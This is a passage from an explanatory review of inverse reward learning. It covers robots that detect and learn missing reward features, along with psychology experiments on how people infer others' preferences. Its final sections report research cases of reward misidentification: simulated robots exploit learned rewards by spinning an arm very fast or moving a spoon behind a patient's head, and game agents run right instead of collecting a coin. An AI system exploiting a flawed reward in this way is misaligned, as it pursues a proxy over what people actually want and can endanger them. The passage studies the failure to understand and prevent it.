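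A robot can also detect a missing feature without β. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024), the robot uses the person's corrections to narrow the set of possible weights. If no weights in the original set match what the person wants, the remaining set shrinks to zero volume at the edge of the original one, and the algorithm reports that its hypothesis space is wrong. But if a careless correction can permanently rule out the right weights, it could trigger the same report even when the hypothesis space is correct.

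### Data that could separate the explanations

Bobu and colleagues ask for more varied data, and the simplest way to get it is to change the layout. In their study, the instruction to protect the body led to a clear warning when the person was in one position, but to a confident mistake for some people when the position changed. Moving the laptop between demonstrations would break the link between the two distances.

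It would also help to have each person demonstrate a task that the robot already has a feature for. If their β is high on that task and low on the new one, general clumsiness is not the cause of the low β, though the new task may simply be harder.

Repeated demonstrations of the same movement also add information, because a feature varies little across them when people pay attention to it. Merker and colleagues simulate how much each feature would vary with and without attention and compare this with the real demonstrations. Their method covers only features on the robot's list, but an engineer could apply the same idea to anything the sensors record. If the cup's distance from the body hardly varies while β is low under every θ, body distance is a good candidate for the missing feature.

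People may not be able to identify the problem by watching the robot. Merker and colleagues had twelve people teach a real arm to carry a mug, and told them all four things that mattered. Each person taught the arm under three conditions: after watching it perform the task with its current reward, after it named the feature it needed help with, and with no guidance. People who had watched the arm often misjudged which feature it needed help with. On a scale from 0 to 1, the arm's score rose by 0.021 with the new demonstrations when it had named the feature, but fell by 0.016 when people had watched it and by 0.018 when they had no guidance. Much of this difference came from the learning algorithm, which could give more weight to the named feature because it had information about what people were attending to. With the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer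 significant.

People who choose between two finished movements don't have to steer an arm or plan a path, which removes much of the clumsiness from the data. Merker and colleagues ask such questions about features that the demonstrations left underspecified. In simulation, their method did up to 30.8% better than standard question-asking when the robot could ask only a few questions.

To detect a missing feature, the robot can instead show the person two movements with the same efficiency, table and laptop totals, one of which passes closer to their body. The model gives both movements the same reward, so its noisy choice rule predicts that the person will choose each about half the time, whatever θ and β are. A careless person would do that too. Someone with no preference has only about a one in a thousand chance of picking the movement farther from their body ten times out of ten, so a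 person who does so almost certainly cares about something the robot has no feature for.

A robot that picks its questions to learn as much as possible about θ will never ask this one, because the answer contains no information about θ. Someone would have to add such questions on purpose. They could repeat one pair of movements without guessing what the missing feature is, but people might then stick to their earlier answer. Using several pairs that differ in the same suspected way would avoid this, but someone must first have a guess about the missing feature.

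## Robot experiments on teaching the missing feature

A robot can infer that a feature is missing without having a formula for it. A person who pushes the arm away from the laptop may know exactly what bothers them but be unable to write it as a function of joint positions. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) had people teach the feature by moving the arm instead. Researchers later examined whether the robot needs a new feature. It may already have the right one in a form that fails when objects move, or the demonstrations may not have determined its weight.

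### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

When the estimated β for a push falls below 0.1, the robot stops and asks for *feature traces*. A feature trace is a movement along which the unknown feature steadily decreases. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person places the robot's hand directly above it and moves the hand sideways until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights. Unlike a demonstration, a trace starts somewhere the cup should never be. The person doesn't have to give numerical ratings, which people give unreliably.

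A neural network φ takes the positions of the arm's joints and the objects as input, 27 numbers in all, and returns a value for the feature. For any two states s and s′, these values give a probability that s has more of the feature:

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

This is the noisy choice rule for two options, with the feature in place of the reward. Within a trace, every earlier state should have a higher value than every later one. All traces should also start at the same high value and end at the same low one. In the version that Bobu and colleagues published in 2022, the network minimises

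L = −Σ ln P(s ≻ s′) − λ Σ [ln P(s ≻ s′) + ln P(s′ ≻ s)].

The first sum covers all ordered pairs within a trace. The second covers pairs of starting states and pairs of end states. Its penalty per pair is smallest, at 1.39, when the two values are equal, and rises to 2.25 when they differ by 2. Ten traces of 31 states each provide 4,650 ordered pairs (465 per trace) but only 90 pairs of starts or ends. To balance the two sums, the researchers set λ to 10 and included each of the 90 pairs several times.

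The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the push it could not explain. Because the push changes the new feature's value, the robot can now adjust that feature's weight and plan a new movement.

The order of the states in a trace does not fully determine the feature's shape. Closeness and squared closeness, for example, give the same order, so the curve between the two ends depends partly on the training procedure. A learned feature can therefore order the states correctly and still have the wrong shape, which would matter when the robot has to trade it off against another feature.

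### How well the learned features generalise

The researchers first provided the traces themselves for six features with known formulas. They compared each learned feature with its formula at 10,000 random positions within the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough to teach either height above the table or horizontal closeness to the laptop. The network learned only the rough outline of the hardest feature, which penalised passing above either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, between them.

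The network learned that feature much better when it received only the nine relevant numbers, the positions of the hand and the two objects. Including the other joints had made learning worse because they move with the hand, so the network could use the elbow's position in place of the hand's. Training on positions and rotations together also made some features worse, so the researchers chose one or the other for each feature. They also tested an automatic method, which chose correctly about 85% of the time. With this approach, the designer doesn't have to write the feature's formula, but someone still has to decide which measurements it may use.

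They then compared the method with deep IRL, in which a neural network learns the reward directly from positions using demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot lacked one feature: closeness to the laptop, height above the table or closeness to the person. The true reward weighted the missing feature and one known feature equally and gave the cup's tilt no weight. The deep network also received the known features. Each method had up to ten recordings, and the demonstrations were about twice as long as the traces.

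The reward with the taught feature was closer to the true reward than the deep network's was across the 10,000 positions, whatever the amount of data (p < 0.0001). As the number of traces grew, the error of the reward with the taught feature fell, while the deep network's error showed no such trend. The researchers also planned movements between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions, and those planned using the taught feature scored better on the true reward (p = 0.0001).

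In a harder test, the robot started with no features. It received ten traces for each feature plus one, two or three demonstrations, depending on the number of features in the true reward. The deep network received 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. It eventually did well when only height above the table mattered, but it did worse than the robot with taught features when the reward combined two or three features.

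These comparisons favour taught features because the true reward was always a weighted sum of features that a person could teach one at a time. The methods compared also differed in the type of data they used, not only in how they learned. Bobu and colleagues point out that traces include states that good demonstrations avoid, and that they separate learning what matters from learning how much it matters. A deep network that also learned from traces might have closed part of the gap, but the researchers did not test one.

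### Twelve novices in a simulator

The pandemic ruled out a study with the real arm, so twelve people with technical backgrounds taught a simulated one by dragging it with a cursor. After a practice round, each gave ten traces for each of the three features from the earlier tasks. The resulting features had errors much closer to those of expert-taught features than to those of untrained networks. The difference between novices and experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but with twelve people this doesn't show that novices taught as well as experts.

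When the robot lacked only one feature, the version novices taught it led to a better reward than deep IRL did (p < 0.0001), even though deep IRL had expert demonstrations on the real arm. When the robot had to build its whole reward from features that novices had taught, the advantage was no longer reliable. Bobu and colleagues suspect that the clumsy interface, which several participants complained about, caused this. Errors in several features may also add up.

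The researchers told participants which feature to teach and showed them a picture of the practice feature, so the study doesn't test whether someone who has just pushed a robot can work out what bothered them and turn it into a set of traces.

### A feature that stayed behind when the laptop moved

A network trained with the laptop in one place may learn to penalise that part of the table instead of closeness to the laptop. If someone then moves the laptop, the robot avoids the empty spot and carries coffee over the keyboard. When the person pushes the arm away, β is low, so the robot asks for a new feature. It may end up with a separate feature for each laptop position, and spurious correlations become more likely as the list of features grows.

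Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a check before the robot asks for anything. The robot measures how far the laptop has moved. It then shifts both its planned path and the path after the push by the same amount, back to where the laptop used to be. For each feature, it computes

β̂_Δ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*_Δ‖²)),

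where u is the actual push and u*_Δ is the gentlest push that would have changed the feature by the same amount on the shifted path. As in the earlier formula for β̂, k is the number of components of the push and λ is the cost of effort. If β̂_Δ is high for some feature, that feature belongs to the object that moved, and the robot moves the feature along with it. If β̂_Δ is low for every feature, the robot concludes that one is missing and asks for traces.

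In one example, a simulated robot arm has features for a laptop and a vase, and a person pushes the arm away from the laptop's new position. The features are penalties, so a lower total is better.

| Path | Laptop feature | Vase feature |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 0 | 0 |
| After the push | 0 | 0 |
| Planned, shifted to the laptop's old position | 20.13 | 0 |
| After the push, shifted in the same way | 18.6 | 0 |

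At the laptop's new position, the push changes neither feature's value, but on the shifted paths it lowers the laptop cost by about 1.5 and leaves the vase cost unchanged. The robot therefore correctly links the laptop feature to the laptop, and can then correct the feature without new teaching.

This example shows that the calculation can work, but Lourenço and colleagues report no error rates and did not run a user study. They assume that each push concerns a single feature, and someone has to tune the threshold between high and low values by hand. Their test doesn't cover features that are wrong even in the original layout, or people whose planning differs from the assumed model.

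A stand-in for the missing feature could also make the test give the wrong result. Suppose the laptop's new position is right in front of the person, and the person pushes the cup away from their own body. The push also moves the cup away from the laptop, so the shifted laptop feature explains the push well. The robot would then shift its laptop feature and never ask about the body.

### Indifferent or distracted

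The robot's laptop feature can also be correct but underspecified, because the person was concentrating on something else. In May 2026, Merker and colleagues modelled this by giving each feature i its own β:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ β_i θ_i φ_i(τ)).

The demonstrations depend only on the product of β_i and θ_i, so indifference (θ_i = 0) and inattention (β_i = 0) produce the same data. The demonstrations determine how the features trade off against each other if all features share a single β, but not if each has its own.

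A feature varies less when people attend to it, so the robot compares each feature's variance across ten demonstrations with its variance in simulated demonstrations. It then calculates the probability of every possible set of neglected features (16 sets for four features, 256 for eight) and picks the most probable one. Features that nobody cares about also vary widely, so a language model first removes those that seem irrelevant to the task.

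This check works only if the layout allows the feature to vary. If the laptop is at the far edge of the table, its distance from the cup may hardly change, whether or not anyone pays attention to it.

The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. If the person now keeps a steady distance, they were distracted before. If the distance still varies, they probably don't care about it. When refitting, the robot assumes high attention to the laptop and low attention to everything else in the new demonstrations, and the reverse in the old ones. It uses the same weights θ for both sets.

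Merker and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm with four relevant features. The simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of them, followed by up to five targeted ones. The researchers then calculated the true reward of the 20 test movements that the learned reward ranked highest. The method did better than asking about random features in all four cases with one neglected feature. It also did better with two, though how much better depended on the pair. When the neglected feature was height above the table, the robot did well even before asking, because movements that were good on the other three features also tended to stay low.

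### What people did when the robot named a feature

In the twelve-person study with a real robot arm, most of the gain from naming a feature came from the assumptions about attention used in refitting. The demonstrations help explain why, since naming a feature barely changed the average distance people kept. On a scale where higher means farther away, the average distance from the person was 0.412 without guidance and 0.418 when the robot named that feature. For the laptop, the averages were 0.378 and 0.380. Naming a feature mainly made people less careful about the others. When the robot named distance from the person, for example, laptop distance varied more than three times as much between participants.

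Participants also differed more on the named feature itself, with the standard deviation of their average distances from the person rising from 0.022 to 0.099. Merker and colleagues attribute this to an ambiguous request. Some participants thought they should show a safe working distance and came closer, while others stayed as far away as they could. A robot that pooled these demonstrations would be averaging two different interpretations of the request.

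People did not find the task significantly easier when the robot named the feature. Five of the twelve preferred the version that named the feature, and five preferred to watch the robot's current attempt first. One person who preferred to watch first said it was easier to correct an existing path slightly than to invent a new one.

The study did not test the distinction between indifference and distraction. Participants knew that all four features mattered, so nobody was indifferent, and the robot always named the right feature. In a home, the language model would have to recognise indifference in advance, and it can only judge what a typical person cares about. The researchers suggest that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters and request demonstrations only if it does, which seems more direct.

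### Choosing between two movements

Asking for more demonstrations puts the work on someone who has already struggled to give good ones. In October 2026, Merker and colleagues instead had the robot show two movements and ask which the person prefers. Many existing methods choose such questions to learn as much as possible about the weights, starting from the robot's belief after the demonstrations. That belief can be confidently wrong about a neglected feature. If the cup passed the laptop at widely varying distances in the demonstrations, a robot using an ordinary fit concludes that the laptop hardly matters, and the first few questions only correct this mistake.

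With the new method, the robot corrects its belief before it asks a question. It keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about features that received attention, discards what it seemed to learn about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the most informative question is usually about two movements that differ in those features.

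In simulations of 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the corrected belief improved the reward score by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the standard method. A wrong diagnosis reduced the benefit. When the robot misclassified a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded a good estimate and had to recover it through questions.

The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on. In simulation, this worked well at first, but when only one feature was neglected, the reward got worse again as the questions continued. Someone who compares two movements only by distance from the laptop doesn't show how much tilt they would accept for more distance. The weight vector also has a maximum length, so the other weights shrink as the laptop weight grows. The researchers suggest widening the person's focus as the answers come in, but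 have not tested when to do so.

Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions. Correcting the belief and naming the feature each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and the combination worked best. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. Some participants still disliked the naming. One was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, the same trade-off that caused problems in simulation.

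Choosing between movements took much less physical effort than guiding an arm. Participants in the October study rated physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 in the May study, although the two studies had different participants. The difference in overall workload was not statistically significant. The October participants gave no demonstrations. A simulated demonstrator had neglected a feature, and the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis. The study therefore tested the questions only when the robot already knew what to ask about.

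The researchers also had a real robot arm carry a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. When the demonstrations had not accounted for distance from the cat, the standard method still brought the knife close to the cat after ten questions, while the new method kept it away. The stove feature, by contrast, was present but measured distance from the centre of the cooktop, so the hand could pass near the edge and still score well. More questions would refine the feature's weight without correcting its shape.

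### What these methods assume

Both methods from Merker and colleagues cover only features on the robot's list. If body distance is missing from the list, a feature that stands in for it could look well taught. For example, someone who keeps the cup at a steady distance from their body, with the laptop right in front of them, will also keep it at a fairly steady distance from the laptop. The robot would infer that they were paying attention to the laptop, keep the misleading weight on laptop distance, and ask about other features.

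Feature traces don't require such a list, but the robot's sensors must record whatever the feature depends on. If a person wants the arm to move more carefully when the coffee is hot, they can't use traces to teach this to a robot that can't measure temperature. The person must also be able to raise and lower the feature's value on purpose. Bobu and colleagues expect this to be hard for an abstract feature such as comfort, and cumbersome for a strict limit, where the value jumps instead of falling steadily.

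All of these methods rely on a cooperative person who is willing to stop and teach. The participants had instructions, practice and a stated goal. None of the studies tested people who were unsure what they wanted, lost patience after a few traces or gave misleading answers.

The methods also work best when the robot has few problems to correct. Novices' traces helped when one feature was missing, but did not reliably help when novices had to teach every feature. Lourenço and colleagues compare each push with one feature at a time, and the simulated demonstrators neglected at most two of four features. A robot in a new home might have several problems at once, such as a missing feature, a laptop feature that stayed behind when the laptop moved, and a person who wasn't paying attention to the cup's tilt. It would have to choose between asking for traces, shifting a feature and asking a question,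 and a wrong choice could leave it with a duplicate feature or a more confident estimate of the wrong weight.

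## Psychology experiments on how people infer preferences

People also explain one another's behaviour by what they want, usually without a designer to list the features for them. Psychologists have modelled this with much the same mathematics as IRL. In their experiments, people's judgements are often close to those of a model with the right hypothesis space. It is harder to tell whether people find that space themselves, because the instructions or the display usually supplied most of it.

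### Watching an alien in a maze

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes a woman who is walking down the street, then stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be erratic, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be rushing to her next errand. Baker and colleagues propose that observers infer goals by *inverse planning*, in which they assume that other people plan fairly efficiently and use Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the movements.

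In their first experiment, 16 people watched dots move through simple mazes. The instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens, each heading for one of three marked places, A, B or C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The animation paused at various points, and people rated how likely each goal was. If an alien went around the wall when a gap offered a shorter way to B, people soon doubted that it was going to B. If the wall had no gap, the same path left A and B about equally likely.

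In the second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier moment. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths by one alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. Baker and colleagues compared the answers with four models, which use the same noisy choice rule but differ in the goals they allow. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average answers.

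| What the model assumes | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Stops on the way to a fixed goal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is whatever the last move pointed to | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The model with one fixed goal did worst in every experiment. It can treat a detour only as noise, so in the first experiment it matched people best with a β of 0.5, compared with 2 to 2.5 for the other models, even though the paths and ratings were the same for all four. Allowing too few possible goals made the aliens look erratic, much as leaving out a feature made a careful person at the kitchen table look careless.

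The third experiment comes closest to hiding the true reason. The screen showed the alien's final goal but no stops along the way. When several paths from different starting points all made a detour through the same empty square, people predicted that the alien would pass through that square again from a new starting point. They did not predict this when the path was no longer than needed to get around the wall, or when the paths had no square in common. The best model allowed a stop at any square, so the researchers did not have to specify the right one in advance. But they did have to decide that stops were possible, and one of the two routes they offered people went through that square.

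Different models matched people best in different experiments, so Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose a hypothesis space as well as a goal. They calculated the probability each model gave to all the paths in an experiment together. In all three experiments, the model that gave the paths the highest probability also matched people best. An observer who started with all four hypothesis spaces could therefore have picked the one that best matched people from the paths alone. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that asking what an alien had in mind earlier may also have biased the answers, because the question hints that the alien's goal has since changed.

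### Children and the squirrel's favourite toy

A goal in a maze is a place, but to predict which unfamiliar objects someone will like, an observer needs features. In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) tested whether children reason about people's choices as economists reason about buyers. They used the economists' logit model, with toys or food as the products. In this model, the child starts with a belief that the feature weights are spread around zero and updates it after each observed choice. The researchers compared the model mainly with the results of earlier studies.

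In one of these, three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs from a box. They were then given a disc and two other toys and picked the one they thought the squirrel liked. They did this twice, with different toys. When discs made up 18% of the box, children picked the squirrel's toy an average of 1.67 times out of 2. The average fell to 1.29 when discs made up half the box and 0.96 when the box held only discs. A squirrel with no preference would draw five discs in a row 3% of the time from the half-and-half box and 0.02% of the time from the box with few discs. The model's predictions followed the same pattern as the children's choices, with a mean squared error of 0.008.

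The model treats choices from a box full of discs as uninformative, yet children picked the disc somewhat more often than chance. The difference was not statistically significant. Lucas and colleagues got a closer fit by adding an option that the squirrel had but didn't take, such as leaving the toys alone. If children think this way, they are assuming an option that nobody showed them.

Another study tested generalisation to new objects. Two-year-olds saw two adults with opposite tastes react to four pairs of objects, and then played with the objects themselves. Each adult then looked into a closed container and either called the hidden object a favourite or expressed dislike for it. The child could choose one of the hidden objects. The model infers each adult's weights from the first objects, uses the adult's reaction to infer which features the hidden object probably has, and combines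 these with the child's own weights. It predicted the overall pattern, including that children rely more on a shared taste when the new object is of a similar kind, but the children's choices were more extreme than it predicted.

The researchers had to make up the model's features themselves, and the fit hardly depended on whether they used 12 or 30. This supports the idea that children generalise through shared features, but it also means that the data provide little evidence about which features children use.

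Children may also revise what kinds of preferences they consider possible. When 14-month-olds offered food to an adult who had shown delight at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, they offered broccoli only 12.5% of the time, compared with 69% for 18-month-olds. Lucas and colleagues explain this as a switch from a simpler hypothesis space, in which everyone has the same weights, to one in which each person has their own. With few observations, the simpler one explains most choices well enough, because families tend to like similar food. As observations accumulate, small but consistent differences between people count against it.

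Their simulation reproduced this switch, but it relied on invented family meals. It also predicted that offers of crackers would rise before they fell, which the study had not found. The researchers could reduce this mismatch by assuming that children start out 90% confident in the simpler space. A separate experiment gives the account some support. Of the 16-month-olds who saw an adult repeatedly pick a boring toy when most of the toys were exciting, 44% later offered her a boring toy, compared with 9% of those who saw her choose when all the toys were boring.

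### Which choices reveal a preference

Adults face the same problem when a choice has several possible explanations. Suppose Alice orders the only lunch box with an aubergine sandwich, which is also the only one with a cookie. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) asked 85 students to rank 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item, X. The items were sweets for about half of the students and electric shocks for the rest, who ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser tolerated shock X well.

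Jern and colleagues again used a logit model, without fitting any of its settings to the rankings. Its rank correlation with the average ranking was 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks. They compared it with a set of ten rules of thumb, such as counting the options that the person passed up. After fitting, these rules reached average correlations of 0.77 and 0.69 on choices held back for testing. A version designed to avoid overfitting did better, with 0.85 and 0.88. Individual students varied, though, and for 21 of the 39 in the final shock data, a single rule of thumb fitted their ranking better than the model did.

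Another experiment, with 30 participants, tested whether observers expect others always to choose the best option. If they did, seeing a choice repeated would tell them nothing new. Participants instead treated repeated choices as stronger evidence. Jern and colleagues included randomness in their model to account for hidden factors behind a choice, such as calories or a wish for variety. As with a low β, the experiment can't show whether participants were allowing for such factors or expected others to be careless.

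Every item in these choices was visible and had its own colour, so participants never had to discover what the options consisted of.

### Someone who does not notice the shortcut

An observer who knows everything a person cares about can still infer the wrong preference if the two see the situation differently. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies a planner who uses a simplified picture of the world, called a *construal*. People simplify because planning with every detail takes effort. Someone who doesn't notice that part of the street is a bike lane may stand in it, and a naive observer might conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them.

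Their main example is another Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard reachable only through unlocked buildings, and Alice thinks all the buildings are locked, so she gets her coffee at the restaurant. In the experiment, a walker crosses a grid towards a pink or yellow goal. Dark blue blocks stop walkers, but walkers can pass through light blue notches in the blocks. Some walkers treat a whole block as solid, including the notches.

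Standard IRL assumes that the walker plans with the true effects of actions, T. Rane and colleagues instead infer the reward R together with the walker's own picture of those effects, T̃, from the observed path ζ:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃).

They also give an upper limit on how much reward a learner can lose by assuming T:

γ R_max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T̃‖₁,

where γ is the discount factor, R_max is the largest reward for a single step, and the last term is the greatest total difference between the two sets of predicted outcomes for any action. Mistaking one notch for a wall already makes that term 2, its highest possible value. With γ = 0.9, the limit is then 180 times R_max, although no two policies can differ by more than 20 times R_max. For this kind of mistake, the formula therefore allows any loss at all, and the evidence has to come from the simulations.

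In the hardest case, the walker prefers pink but ignores notches. It can reach pink without notches in only one of three grids, so it goes to pink once and yellow twice. The standard method inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink.

A small calculation with invented numbers, which ignores the exact routes, shows why. Suppose walkers choose their preferred goal 90% of the time when both seem reachable, and always choose yellow when pink seems closed off. If the walker knows about notches, one trip to pink and two to yellow have a probability of 0.081 for someone who prefers yellow and 0.009 for someone who prefers pink, which makes a preference for yellow 90% likely. If the walker doesn't know about notches, the same trips have a probability of 0.9 for someone who prefers pink and 0.1 for someone who prefers yellow. When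 all four combinations of preference and knowledge are equally likely at the start, the trips make a preference for pink 83% likely.

Rane and colleagues then showed the paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker knew about the notches and which goal the walker preferred. In the three easier cases, 98% or 99% identified the preferred goal. In the hardest case, 70% did, well above chance. Across the four cases, people's answers about the preferred goal correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the standard one. Four cases are too few to draw much from that difference, so the 70% result is better evidence that people take a walker's beliefs about the world into account.

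The instructions helped participants do so by explaining that notches are hard to see, that some walkers might not be paying attention to them, and that walkers always pick their favourite colour if they think they can reach it. Even though participants had been given the right explanation, 30% still gave the wrong answer. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that they knew which details a walker might overlook, and that real situations have countless more.

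This error also differs from a missing reward feature. The observer's model includes both goals and is wrong only about what the walker believes, as with the person who walked to a closed café. The walker overlooks a distinction that the observer can see, whereas a robot without a body feature is an observer that misses a distinction the person makes. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. That argument would cover both cases, but the maze experiment tested only the first.

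### Reasons that were not on the list

Short lists of possible goals are still common in this research. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026), a model's predictions of when people would observe others correlated with what people did at 0.94 in an experiment with one possible goal and 0.91 in an experiment with three. *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment* (2026) argues that the restriction partly reflects how people think, and that people using ordinary Theory of Mind consider only goals they already know, in part because imagining alternatives takes effort.

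In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) didn't give participants a list of possible goals. Instead, 100 people watched someone stack lettered blocks to spell a word and typed in guesses about what it was. It could be any English word of three to eight letters, and the available blocks could spell between 145 and 807 words. The researchers' model proposes words that would complete the letters stacked so far, and drops those that later moves make implausible. For example, if the builder puts "i" on top of "n" and "k", the model proposes "pink". If the builder then adds "p" and puts "t" on top of it, "pink" becomes unlikely, because the builder would have to take the "t" off.

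This model matched people best when it kept only two candidates at a time. Its guesses overlapped with people's by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for a model that considered every possible word and 0.44 between two random halves of the participants. When the first few moves suggested the wrong word, people tended to stick with it for a while. People thus seem to work with a very short list but replace the entries as they go. (Programs such as *AutoToM* (2025) use a language model to propose the entries.) The evidence for replacement may look slightly stronger than it is, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues excluded 139 of 800 sets of responses in which people added guesses but never removed any. They attributed this to people not following the instructions, but some of those people may not have reconsidered their guesses.

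Participants still knew that the goal was a word. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, studied what people infer when no ordinary goal fits. In their first experiment, 128 adults watched an animated character called Tim jump, slide left, jump and slide right. In one version, these movements sorted coloured balls into boxes, and in the other, Tim made them in an empty space. The adults then described Tim's intention in their own words. Over three experiments, people concluded that the movements themselves were the goal only if the movements looked intentional and were not an efficient way to achieve anything else.

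People can explain puzzling behaviour by adding a new kind of goal instead of treating the behaviour as noise, but they do this only as a last resort. Schachner and Carey suggest this is because every possible movement fits some goal of this kind, so such a goal predicts little, and an ordinary goal that fits equally well is the better explanation.

But Tim had no hidden reason, so the experiment can't show whether people infer hidden reasons correctly. Someone who sees a demonstrator move a cup in a wide curve, but can't see the person the demonstrator is avoiding, might decide that the demonstrator likes wide curves.

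Lucas and colleagues raise the same worry about children, who might attribute someone's choices to a visible feature when the person is really choosing by a correlated feature that the children haven't noticed. None of these experiments tested this. An experiment could have a puppet choose toys that rattle, nearly all of them red, while the child can't hear the rattle. If the puppet later chose a rattling blue toy over a silent red one, the child could treat the choice as a slip, decide that the puppet had changed its mind, or shake the blue toy to find out what was different about it.

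## Features learned from data or proposed by language models

In most of these studies a person chose the model's features, and many of the errors followed from that choice. A neural network could instead learn the features from everything the sensors record, but the work on feature traces by Bobu and colleagues (2022) gives a reason to doubt that this would solve the problem. A demonstration shows a good movement without showing which aspect of it was good, so a network can fit it equally well with a reward for upright cups or for curved paths in general.

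### Two early methods

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, automated part of the designer's work. Their algorithm starts with a large collection of simple features and joins the relevant ones into logical conjunctions, such as "driving fast and close to a police car".

In one test, a simulated expert drove fast but avoided speeding in the right-hand lane. Predictions of the expert's choices were wrong 22.9% of the time with the constructed features and 27.0% of the time with only a weighted sum of the original features. The two methods differed more in how the car drove. With the constructed features, it averaged a speed of 2.31, close to the expert's 2.41, while with the weighted sum it soon slowed down and averaged 1.07. A third method matched the expert's average speed exactly but sometimes sped in the right-hand lane.

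Their next method, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), replaces the weighted sum with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model in which similar situations tend to have similar rewards. The method also learns how much each feature contributes to similarity, so irrelevant features contribute almost nothing. The reward can be nearly any smooth function of the others.

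Levine and colleagues tested each inferred reward in the environment where they had fitted it and in four new random ones. On a simulated highway, the expert drove as fast as possible except near police cars. When the features recorded only whether a distance was below some threshold, earlier methods did nearly as well as the paper's new method on the original highway but much worse on new highways. Levine and colleagues conclude that the earlier methods had learned a reasonable reward but had not expressed it in the correct features.

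Both methods can correct a feature's shape and ignore unnecessary features, but they cannot add missing inputs. If the simulator had not recorded which vehicles belonged to the police, no combination of the remaining features could have fully expressed the expert's rule.

### Accurate rewards that led to bad behaviour

Later work replaced demonstrations with comparisons between two trajectories, and the feature list with a neural network. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this approach on three simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a patient's arm. *Causal confusion* means that a model relies on features that merely correlate with the ones that determine the preferences.

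Each task had a predefined true reward, which the researchers used to label 52,326 pairs of trajectories. They fitted a network to these labels and checked it on comparisons between 60 other trajectories. They then used reinforcement learning to train one robot on the learned reward and, for comparison, another on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
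|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

These results came from a fault in the learned reward, not from a failure to optimise it. In the reaching task, the learned reward gave the unsuccessful robot a score of 45.0 and the robot trained on the true reward only 3.4, so the optimiser had found behaviour with a very high learned reward.

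This check is useful because a robot can pursue the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always on the right during training. Agents correctly rewarded for getting the coin could still learn to run to the right instead.

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun it very fast. In the training data, states with high reward had slightly higher joint speeds, so the network learned a small positive effect of speed on reward. The recorded speeds were modest, but an arm spinning much faster can turn that small effect into a large reward. Joint speed had become a stand-in feature, although nobody had listed it as something people might care about.

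The feeding robot had a wrongly shaped feature. The true reward depended on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. Most recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, and the network learned to reward a smaller *signed* difference, which becomes increasingly negative after the spoon passes the mouth. The robot therefore received more reward for moving the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

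### Why the held-out test missed the error

The held-out trajectories came from the same source as the training data, a competent robot with varying amounts of random movement added. Signed and unsigned distance rank two spoons in the same order when both are in front of the face. Suppose one recorded movement in fifty ended behind the head, and the network misranked every pair that included one but ranked all other pairs correctly. It would still rank about 96% of pairs correctly, because 0.98 × 0.98 is 0.96, but the optimiser could end every movement behind the head.

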